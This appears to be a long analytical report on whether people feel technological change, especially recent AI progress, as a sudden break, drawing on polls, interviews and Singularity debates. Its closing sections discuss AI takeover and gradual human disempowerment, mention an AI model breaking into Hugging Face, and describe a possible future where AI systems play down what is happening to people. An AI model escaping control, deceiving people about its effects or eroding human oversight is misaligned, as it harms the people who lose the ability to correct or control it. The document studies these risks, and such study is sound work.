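In *Understanding the Digital Transformation*, Armin Grunwald describes another way people can experience such a change, which he calls a gradual disruption. Electronic payment, for example, began as a convenience, and people used less and less cash. If cash disappears, everyone will depend completely on the payment network, though no single purchase will have caused this. People may notice the transition only when the network fails, and so feel a sudden break years after the change that caused it.

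### Why some machines inspire awe

The historian David Nye tried to explain such differences in *American Technological Sublime* (1994). He uses "the sublime" to mean repeated experiences of awe and wonder, often with some terror, that people have in front of a landscape or a machine. *Technology as a social collective experience of nation building* (Sousa, 2010) summarizes his distinction between objects that inspire awe by their force, such as a train or a volcano, and those that do so by their size, such as a bridge or a skyscraper. Crowds are important to his account, and most of his examples are public events such as openings, tours and world's fairs. A passage quoted in First Things' *Technological Sublime* describes how locomotives shook the ground and smelled of smoke, and how a rocket lifts off in silence a few seconds before the roar arrives.

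Nye borrows from Immanuel Kant the condition that the force must be frightening without seeming to threaten the onlooker. This explains why two women in the Kembles' carriage had opposite experiences of the same ride. The daughter felt safe and was delighted, while the mother expected to die and felt only terror.

It also explains why a small factory motor or an email would awe nobody, since neither is large or loud and people rarely gather to watch them. Nye thinks awe wears off in any case, because each machine soon looks small beside its successor. He writes that in each generation "the radically new disappeared into ordinary experience". He thinks the atomic bomb is an exception that nobody can ever domesticate, but the cereal rings suggest that people can domesticate at least the idea of the bomb quite easily.

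The five cases differ in several features that might produce a felt break.

| | Single date | Visible power | Mortal danger | Public ceremony | Who felt a break at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many early passengers |
| Atlantic cable | Yes | No | No | Yes | Large crowds, for a few weeks |
| Electricity | No | At exhibitions | Some | At exhibitions | Adams, and households one at a time |
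| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Much of the public, within days |
| Internet | No | No | No | No | Mostly enthusiasts |

People got very excited about the cable without danger or visible power, and about the bomb without a ceremony, so excitement requires none of these. The railway, the cable and the bomb each had a date on which a great many people learned of the same event. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, and the date may be partly a result of the excitement, since companies and cities hold ceremonies for things they already expect to matter. The railway's directors, for example, planned the Liverpool opening as a publicity event. But danger, visible power, a ceremony and a shared date have little to do with how much a technology later changes people's lives. Electricity and the internet changed a great deal with almost none of these features, while the 1858 cable changed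 very little despite having both a ceremony and a shared date.

The surviving records probably make breaks look more common than they were. Kemble was an actress, Heine a poet and Cousins an editor, while people who simply found the train convenient had little reason to write about it. Many writers were also trying to produce the feeling they described. Smith (2025), in *Technological Determinism*, notes that nineteenth-century writers and artists often deliberately gave locomotives and steamboats lifelike qualities to arouse wonder and sometimes dread. Their testimony proves that people could feel a break at the time, but we can't learn from it how many did. For the atomic bomb we also have opinion polls, and the people polled sound much less shaken than the writers.

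### Whether the Singularity has already happened

Each of these cases concerns a single invention. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson thinks that such inventions together were the Singularity, and that his mother lived through it. She grew up in Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city, which her family visited once a year by overnight steamboat. She knew of the tenor Enrico Caruso from newspapers and was amazed when she first heard him on a record. Later she listened to Roosevelt on the radio and flew to New York in three hours. Bisson believes that technological change has slowed since then, and that the world will have changed little between his own generation's birth and death.

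Near the end of her life, when her mind often went back to her childhood, her son took her for a drive on the highway around her town. There were neon signs, Elvis was on the radio, and the car phone rang. She sat up and asked, "What happened here?" She was like the brother who comes back to the frozen lake after six weeks away. She had lost the decades in between, so she saw the whole change at once. When she lived through those decades, the changes came one at a time, and she marveled at some and got used to them all. The story is consistent with gradualism, but it comes from her son, who had a point to make, and not from her.

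Bisson is right that travel has hardly become faster since the first jet airliners. He was wrong to think that computers would never produce anything we hadn't programmed them to produce. They have since proved theorems that no person had proved. Change in human life can slow in one respect while it speeds up in another, so whether his mother's generation saw more change than ours depends on what we count.

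Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, identifies the Singularity with the industrial revolution and thinks it was over by the end of 1918. He goes through the usual criteria, including unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting transformation of human life, and vast inhuman systems that process information and control people, namely markets and bureaucracies. He says these systems are not even intelligent in the way that people are. His Singularity therefore has two of the three elements that Bostrom distinguished, very fast change and unpredictability, but lacks superintelligence.

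Shalizi and Bisson can't both be right about the date, because almost everything that Bisson's mother marveled at reached her after 1918. The economist Brad DeLong, in *As Cosma Shalizi Says the Singularity*, divides the transformation into two stages, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010. Nobody lived long enough to compare the beginning of the transformation with its end, so Kelly's claim holds up well for the transformation as a whole. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only after 1884, when Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published. Shalizi alludes to Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends.

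Still, people could tell they were living through an unusual time, even if they disagreed about how unusual. A contributor to The Spectator (1937) doubted that speed had made people more restless than their ancestors, and thought the past century had mostly removed waste and friction from life. The philosopher John Dewey, whom Grunwald quotes, had written in 1931 that homes, governments and personal relations were all visibly changing, and that as soon as people began to understand one change, another replaced it. Dewey described constant upheaval rather than one sudden break, which fits neither Kelly's expectation that life will seem ordinary nor Vinge's that the old rules will disappear all at once.

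## How people have experienced advances in AI since 2016

Pollsters have asked thousands of ordinary people the same questions about AI year after year, which no one did for the railway or the Atlantic cable. We can therefore compare people whose skills AI has overtaken with everyone else, and the two groups have had very different experiences.

### Lee Sedol

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, the best Go player of his generation, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. Go players place black and white stones on a grid to surround territory, and many people thought the game was too complex for machines. Lee accepted the match because he thought it would be fun, and he writes in *8 years later* that he expected to win easily. He lost four games to one while more than 200 million people watched.

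Lee told reporters he was very surprised because he had never thought he would lose. He had assumed that machines would beat humans someday, but "I just didn't think it was here yet", he later told The New York Times in an interview that The Star reprinted as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). By late 2015, AlphaGo had already won all five games of a closed-door match against a three-time European champion.

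Lee Sedol took years to work out what his 2016 loss to AlphaGo meant. That year he said the defeat was his, not humanity's, according to ZDNet Korea. When he retired in November 2019, he said that even if he became the best human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). By 2024 he was saying that the defeat had felt like his "entire world" collapsing and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

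He explained this most fully in an August 2026 interview with the Korean journalist Yeon (2026). He said he had learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers, and AI had turned studying it into reading an answer sheet. He had hoped to inspire other players by showing them new ways to play, but he couldn't once everyone had to follow the machine. His profession had lost its meaning for him, so he had to find something else to do. He laughed as he called himself the first person to lose his job to AI, and said he was still looking for his main work.

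Lee felt a sudden break during one week in 2016, and what it meant to him changed over the following years. His words at the time show that he was shocked. His darker descriptions came later, when he knew what AI had gone on to do, and that knowledge may have influenced them.

Lee left professional Go, but the defeat did not force him out, since the profession has continued and adapted to AI much as Altman would expect. His older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, also a professional, remembered thinking "This can't be" during the match, but he still competes and trains with AI. Shin Jinseo, one of today's top players, told an audience in 2026 that everyone now studies with AI, according to Asia Today. He found AI's style creative and fun and changed his own fighting style to resemble it, though he warned players not to give up their own style altogether.

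Lee has become more cheerful about AI. In March 2026 he went back to the hotel where he had played AlphaGo and talked a set of AI agents through building a Go program. They took about 20 minutes, and he thought the result was probably stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced (The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*). He called the speed of change "astonishing" and said that the human game could continue, because a person's moves carry personality and emotion. The company that sells the agents organized the event, which is a reason to discount some of his enthusiasm. But AI could still astonish him after he had followed it closely for ten years. He still remarks on AI, though it seems to hurt him less, whereas the Twitter users stopped remarking on weather that still bothered them.

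### Mathematicians in 2026

In February 2026 the mathematician Martin Hairer considered his field quite safe, because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog that quoted him, compared AI to an early-career graduate student, but added that a few months earlier AI had not proved any new theorems. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, written that March, the doctoral student seewoo5 (2026) advised others at the same stage not to worry too much, but warned that later readers might find the piece outdated.

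The warning was justified. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

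Mathematicians' mood was still mixed in the middle of this run. A reporter who interviewed more than 20 of them at their international congress in July was surprised to find that many were optimistic about their own work and expected AI to complement them (Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, was not optimistic. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do, and he was leaving to work on safety at OpenAI.

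Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at MIT, then surveyed 268 early-career researchers at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8 (*Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, 2026). About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, and most were in the United States. When asked whether the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months", 69.9 percent said it had fallen. Aaj Tak, an Indian news outlet, reports that 9 percent said it had risen, 76.5 percent felt less motivated to do research, and 54.8 percent did not enjoy using AI for it.

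The survey spread through department email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so the sample was not random, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check and warn that their own opinions may have affected the questions. The main question measured only the direction of change, so a student who had gone from 90 to 85 percent sure of staying counted the same as one who had decided to quit. It asked about recent months, which might lead people to describe a slow change of mind as a recent one. On the other hand, the survey probably missed some of the worry, because almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further open problems.

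The written answers give more detail about what had changed. One respondent had spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. The respondent was upset and decided to stop attempting technical proofs alone. Another worried that AI had devalued papers written before it existed, because it could now produce many of them in one attempt. A third got more done with AI but had become much more pessimistic, expecting it to overtake them within a year or so even at choosing problems and seeing the big picture. One person wrote that "AI only really entered my radar around July of this year", so for them the whole change had taken about two or three months.

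Others felt no such loss. One respondent had never cared much about being first to prove something: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another had tried AI on a small problem, received a faulty proof, and considered it a waste of time and money. A student expected to have to leave mathematics eventually, but planned to ignore this for now and carry on. From outside, that student's days would look as ordinary as Kelly predicts, even though their expectations about the future had changed.

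Several respondents thought that job security made it easier for tenured professors to stay calm. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), an established mathematician, writes that "at this stage in my career, AI is a fantastic tool". He had used it to prove new theorems, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. He also feared that people might destroy something irreplaceable before they knew how to protect it. Job security probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Tsimerman had about as much of it as a mathematician can have.

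### Programmers

Programmers had reached this point somewhat earlier. Pesce inferred their grief mostly from online reports, but some programmers described it themselves. In *We mourn our craft*, published that February, Lawson (2026) complained that AI was reducing programmers to something like airport security agents, who check that the machine has not put anything dangerous into the product. He wrote that the worst fact about the tools was "that they work", and told doubters to wait six months.

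The next day Hanselman (2026), in *Is the craft dead?*, took the opposite view. He had been paid to write code for 35 years, and he thought the shift to AI was "just like the move from assembler to C", when programmers switched from instructions close to the machine's own to a more readable language. He saw AI as another in a series of aids that included tools that suggest code as you type and websites from which people copy it.

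The two men were describing the same tools, so the rate of technical progress can't explain why they disagreed. Les Orchard, a developer whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggests a reason: some programmers always loved the craft, while others mainly wanted to make something work. The two groups were hard to tell apart while both had to write code by hand. Once a machine could write it, those who wanted working software got it faster, and those who loved the craft lost that part of the job. Jeremy Scheff, in an "obituary for programming" that Willison also quotes, recalls that programmers "got paid to work on tricky little logic puzzles". He could still solve such puzzles as a hobby, but that would not bring back the job.

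*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a study of software engineers, found that more experienced engineers perceived a larger difference between programming with AI and without it. They may have more habits for AI to disrupt, or they may remember programming without it better. Hanselman shows that long experience can also make a change look familiar, because a person who has lived through several changes can compare the new one with them.

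### Everyone else

Most people were using AI much less than programmers during this time. In *Programming in 2026*, Montalenti (2026) observes that coding agents went from applied research to a central product of the big AI companies within six to nine months, while hundreds of millions of other people had spent two or three years using chatbots as an odd alternative to Google.

Gallup has tracked AI use at work since 2023, when 21 percent of American employees used it at least occasionally (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The share who used it at least a few times a year reached 40 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 45 percent that August (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). It was 50 percent in February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*) and 53 percent in August 2026 (Gallup). Use rose by roughly ten percentage points a year, with no obvious jump.

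Regular use is rarer. In August 2026, 32 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16 percent used it daily, up from 10 percent daily a year before. The share of employees using it daily thus grew by a little over half in a year, while the length of task that AI could complete in METR's tests was growing about tenfold a year. Use is similarly limited outside work. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults did not use chatbots at all in February 2026, and 24 percent used them daily.

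These figures support Sutskever's explanation of why life still felt normal more than they support Patel's, because many people seldom or never used AI and so could hardly have become used to it. But people can get used to hearing about a technology they don't use.

Public opinion of AI has changed less steadily than its use. Pew Research Center has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently. The figures in the table come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

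| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Pew's next survey began on December 12. Concern about AI was only one point higher than a year earlier, so the release did not alarm the public at once. By the following summer, concern had risen by 14 points, mostly because fewer people felt equally concerned and excited. In between, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, and prominent researchers warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Pew did not measure concern during those eight months, so we can't tell whether it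 jumped in one week or rose evenly.

After that the overall figure barely moved for three years, even as AI improved enormously. A Gradualist could say that people had become used to AI, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. It must therefore have fallen slightly among older people. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Many of them have most of their careers ahead of them, like the mathematicians who answered the MIT survey.

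Pew's question measures concern about AI, which people can feel for years without experiencing a sudden break. Enthusiasts can also experience a break without being concerned. The latest survey predates the autumn of 2026, so it can't show whether the run of results in mathematics or that year's security incidents changed public opinion.

### The day GPT-4o disappeared

Some ordinary users experienced a loss they could date exactly. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

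Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote "I lost Solace today", apparently their name for the model. A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers posts in Japanese and English, includes posts from a Japanese user who cried all morning and from someone who calmly compared the two models' performance.

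*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting surged when GPT-4o was first removed and rose even higher around its final removal, although users had two weeks' warning and had already lost the model once. Warning doesn't seem to have prevented the reaction, though by then the users were also better organized. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 29 percent mentioned users' rights, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. (A post could give two reasons.)

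The posts came from a tiny and unusually committed minority of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and the accounts in Wu's collection averaged about ten posts each. Lai also points out that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. The studies show that some people felt a break, but not how common that feeling was.

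Some users felt a sudden break when GPT-5 replaced the model they were used to, but a jump in progress didn't cause it. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and some users said they didn't care whether it was smarter. Many complained that newer models were cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared several generations of GPT models, disputes that a loss of empathy was the difference. These users were hurt by losing something that had become part of their days. Gradualists usually say that people don't feel a break because they get used to new technology, but these users felt one because they had become so used to the old model.

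### Who feels the break

No single position fits all of these experiences. Kelly's prediction that life will seem ordinary fits the slow rise in AI use at work, but not Lee's shock in 2016 or the student whose career plans changed within months. Vinge expected the old rules to disappear all at once, and something like that happened for mathematicians in about seven months, between Hairer's remark in February and the survey in September. During the same period, half of American adults were not using chatbots. The change came early to fields that need few physical experiments.

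Whether someone experiences advances in AI as a sudden break seems to depend more on the person than on the speed of the technology. It matters whether AI can do what they are good at, but the cases of Lee's brother and Hanselman show that this isn't enough to predict a break. It also matters whether they valued the work itself or its results, and whether they have already made their reputation. The significance objection explains this best because it starts from what a change means to a particular person. More's picture of people passing through the transition at different times also fits.

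The contrast makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Brandenberger and colleagues asked mathematicians about their careers, Pew asked the public about its feelings, and Gallup asked employees how often they used a tool. None of them asked mathematicians and people in other jobs the same question. A better survey would ask a large random sample whether AI has divided their lives into a before and an after, and if so when, and compare the answers by occupation and age.

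The speed of change still matters even if groups experience it differently. Suppose AI overtakes the main skill of a different 2 percent of workers each year, and each of them remembers that year as a sudden break. In a survey, the share of workers who had felt a break would rise gradually, by two points a year, and reach half the workforce after 25 years. But if AI overtook the same half within two years, their separate breaks would be close enough together for people to remember them as one.

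## What each view implies for the Singularity thesis

Whether people feel a break matters more to some versions of the Singularity thesis than to others. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted believers into three schools, which roughly match Bostrom's three claims. Each school has a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

The accelerating-change school's core claim is that technological change accelerates. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. The intelligence-explosion school's core claim is that smarter minds could make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process. The event-horizon school's core claim is that the arrival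 of smarter minds would make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, well past the arrival of superhuman machines, assumes that those machines will neither speed up the trend nor make the future unpredictable.

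None of these claims says what people will feel, so people's feelings can count for or against them only indirectly.

| Version of the thesis | If the transition felt gradual | If it felt sudden | If it held a turning point in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Likely if people's standards rise with the technology | Likely for people who expected straight-line growth | Could happen at any point on the curve |
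| Intelligence explosion | Fits a slow explosion, or a fast one that nobody notices in time | Fits a fast explosion, but other events can feel sudden too | Could happen without an explosion |
| Prediction horizon | Possible, because people can get used to things they did not foresee | Shows that forecasts failed, not that forecasting was impossible | Could happen even if people had foreseen the technology |

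Extreme speed can make a change feel like a sudden break, but it can also keep people from noticing the change until it is over. Bostrom distinguishes slow takeoffs to superintelligence, which last decades or centuries, from moderate ones of months or years and fast ones of minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book. A blog summary of the book, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him as writing of the fast case, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." If machines took control in an afternoon, people would feel the consequences but might miss the transition.

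Surprise is also a poor test of the prediction horizon. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a weak player who can't predict any of its moves can still predict that she will lose. Similarly, a shopkeeper might correctly expect a superhuman competitor to ruin her without knowing how, and so not be surprised when it does.

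### From imperceptible to meaningless

Kelly ends his essay in The Technium by calling the Singularity "meaningless". The word comes at the end of an update about the curve argument, where he concludes that every point on an exponential is a singularity. In his levels argument, he writes that the coming shift is "real", though people will not perceive it during the transition.

Kelly's conclusion about the curve is fair if "singularity" means only the place where a curve looks vertical, because that label fits every year and so can't single one out. But "the period when machines took over most scientific research" would fit only some years. A change can also be meaningful even if nobody perceives it. In Kelly's own example of language, people who can talk differ enormously from ancestors who could not, even if no one noticed language begin.

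Kelly also argues that if we count evolution as a kind of learning, intelligence has been making itself smarter all along, with no discrete points to map, and so the Singularity has always been near. He infers from the lack of a boundary that there is no distinct event, and philosophers have studied a similar inference for more than two thousand years.

### The paradox of the heap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It follows that two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and so on up to a million. The argument also runs backward. A million grains make a heap, and taking one away never destroys a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Both conclusions are absurd, and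 most philosophers of vagueness think the reasoning contains a mistake, though they disagree about what it is.

We can replace the grains with days. No machine in 1950 was superhuman at research. If one day's progress never turns a world without such machines into a world with them, there will never be any, however capable machines become. If we start from a future full of superhuman machines and reason backward in the same way, we conclude that they already existed in 1950. The same bad argument can therefore support both the claim that the Singularity will never come and the claim that it was always here.

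The main explanations of the mistake are compatible with a large and real change. According to the epistemic theory, a vague word has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. The Singularity would then have an exact date that no one could ever discover. That is close to Kelly's imperceptible transition, which would be far from meaningless.

Another theory, supervaluationism, holds that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose that "superhuman" could mean better than the best specialists at 90 percent of intellectual jobs, at 99 percent, or at all of them, and that machines reached these levels in 2028, 2031 and 2040. Then "machines became superhuman between 1950 and 2040" is true on every reading, while "machines became superhuman in 2031" is true on only one. A historian could be certain that the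 transition had happened even though no single year was the correct date for it.

Disputes about AI already take this form. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

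Altman's claim that the Singularity has begun led to a similar argument. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, answered that a Singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence. They wrote that a trained model's parameters are fixed, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterward, and people would have to start another training run to make a better one. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, added that the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. These are better reasons to deny a Singularity than the fact that daily life feels normal.

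But self-improvement also comes in degrees. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research, although people still start the training runs. Many stages are possible between AI helping human researchers and AI doing most of the research with some human help, and self-improvement has no obvious starting point among them.

Riemer and Peter's other objection is that humans and machines do not share a single scale of intelligence. The heap argument needs such a scale, like the number of grains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers a similar objection and replies that "expert level at every task" is a coherent standard even if machines' abilities are uneven, and that machines so far meet it at only some tasks. This answers the objection, but the standard can put the date absurdly late, because machines that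 ran every laboratory and government would still fail it if they were worse than experts at folding laundry.

### What remains of Kelly's criticism of dates

Kelly expects a chart drawn in 3006 to show a singularity approaching. This is a good criticism of forecasters who date the Singularity by where a curve looks steep, because no event could prove them wrong. A dated forecast is testable only if the forecaster says beforehand what will have happened by that date.

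Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI around 2029 is testable once people agree on a test. His forecast that people and machines will essentially merge around 2045 is weaker, because it extends a trend sixteen years past the point at which he expects machines to match people. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of extrapolation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasters continue forecasting but state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities instead of a single threshold. A forecaster might give one range of years for machines that can run a research project unaided and another for machines that can run a factory. Her forecast would no longer have a single dramatic date, and most of Kelly's criticism would no longer apply.

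### What we can learn from life feeling normal

Suppose a woman thinks a Singularity is as likely to be under way as not. She believes life would feel normal with probability 0.8 if it were under way and 0.9 if it were not. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Of 1,000 hypothetical cases like hers, 500 have a Singularity under way and 500 do not. Life feels normal in 400 of the cases with a Singularity and 450 of those without one. If her life feels normal, the probability that a Singularity is under way is 400 out of 850, or 47 percent, only slightly below the initial 50 percent. People feel a break in the remaining 100 cases with a Singularity and 50 without one, so if she feels a break, the probability rises to 100 out of 150, or 67 percent.

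The results depend on how differently she expects life to feel in the two cases. The table keeps her even starting odds but varies the probability that life feels normal during a Singularity.

| Expectation | Feels normal if under way | Feels normal if not | Chance it is under way, if life feels normal | Chance it is under way, after a felt break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% | 67% |
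| Closer to Kelly's | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Closer to Vinge's | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 90% |

If Kelly is right that people can't perceive the transition, he can't use the fact that life feels ordinary as evidence against it. But someone who shares Vinge's expectations should take that feeling as strong evidence that the Singularity has not yet arrived.

Her starting probability matters too. If she had begun at 10 percent, feeling normal would lower it to 9 percent, and feeling a break would raise it only to 18 percent. Other possible causes of a felt break also matter. In a decade of war or mass layoffs, people might feel breaks just as often without a Singularity as with one, in which case feeling a break would not change her probability.

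Asking other people may not help much. If ten friends told her that life felt normal and their reports were independent, her probability would fall from 50 percent to 24 percent under the original numbers. But friends read the same news and live in the same economy, so the tenth report adds much less than the first.

It also matters whether the Singularity is supposed to have begun already. Mowshowitz complains that when someone warns that the Singularity will hit hard, people reply that this hasn't come true so far. He says the reply is irrelevant, and he is largely right about a future Singularity. If it will begin in 2035, life in 2026 may feel just as it would if it were never going to happen. The woman's calculation, though, was about a Singularity already under way.

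### Doubling times and adjustment times

Institutions, like individuals, can fall behind a technology that changes faster than they adjust. Suppose a legislature needs five years to notice a problem, pass a law and enforce it. In that time, a technology whose power doubles every ten years will become 1.4 times as powerful. One that doubles every five years will become twice as powerful, and one that doubles every year will become 32 times as powerful.

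While people adjust to a technology, it grows by a factor of 2^(*A*/*D*), where *A* is the time they take to adjust and *D* is the technology's doubling time. The view that change feels gradual is most plausible when *D* is at least as long as *A*. When *D* is much shorter, the technology has already doubled several times by the time people have adjusted.

Grunwald points out that reflection takes time, both to deliberate and to put the conclusions into practice. He worries that companies and governments will stop reflecting because their competitors won't wait. Those that stopped would appear to adjust faster while making worse decisions.

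The doubling time also depends on what drives progress. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. Software has the shortest delays, while producing more chips requires new factories. People could therefore find it harder to keep up with an explosion that needed only software than with one that needed factories.

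The two times are hard to compare because we first have to decide what is doubling. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer is twice as smart if it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or only smarter by a constant amount because it can predict the weather some days further ahead. Suppose computing power doubles every year and each doubling extends a useful weather forecast by three hours. At that rate, a five-day forecast would take 40 years to become a ten-day forecast. The same progress looks much faster than a legislature when measured by computing power, but much slower when measured by forecast length.

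Adjustments also take different amounts of time. A person may stop marveling at a program within weeks, need two years to learn a new trade, and never fully recover from losing the old one. AI could shorten some adjustments, for example by teaching people or helping officials draft rules.

One partial solution is to measure both against the same event. Suppose a worker needs two years to retrain. If her new skill stays in demand for 15 years, she spends two years out of every 17 retraining. If it stays in demand for only one year, that rises to two out of every three. If machines master the skill before she finishes, she never gets to use it. This comparison doesn't require a unit of intelligence, but it covers only her work.

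### A change that never prompts a decision

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a "mañana paradox" in which someone needs to do an unwelcome task, but it never matters whether she does it today or tomorrow, so she never does it.

A gradual transition can work the same way. A town council might use a program to summarize planning applications, then to rank them, and then to draft the decisions, which the councilors sign. Each step saves time and seems much like the last, so the council never decides whether people should keep running the town.

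Grunwald's idea of a gradual disruption is that a stable arrangement can break up slowly as well as suddenly. Bridges and the belts in car engines wear a little every day and keep working until they suddenly fail. Similarly, he thinks people usually can't tell when their dependence on digital networks becomes complete. Early on, the evidence is too weak to justify expensive measures. This is an extreme case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people could easily change the course of a new technology but don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, changing it is hard. Grunwald presents these disruptions as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are.

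*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to human control over society. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in these roles, voting, boycotts and the less visible pressure that comes from being needed may all lose force. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Nobody has to plan this, and it requires no single transformative advance in AI.

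*Gradual Disempowerment* also explains why people might not object in time. In the milder version, people keep getting richer, so the usual statistics look excellent even as people's share of economic influence shrinks. Obvious remedies can backfire. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely more on a government that has less need of them.

The early stages might involve no contest between people and machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. An employer who prefers an applicant with a good AI assistant is still hiring a person. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in military systems might go undetected until people have given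 up authority.

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. It predicts that people will probably go on owning capital after their labor loses its value. Income would then flow to the owners, so power would go to a few people, not to machines alone. The notes suggest that everyone would lose power only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals people didn't intend, though they say only that this is probably so. They offer a guess that universal disempowerment without misalignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but people who owned no capital could still lose it.

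According to the notes, a slow danger also gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help, so most work on it can wait. Waiting is sensible if the signs appear while people can still act on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Someone who waits for proof of the loss may get it only after recovery is no longer possible. That could happen in a future described in the notes, where most people choose AI systems that play down what is happening.

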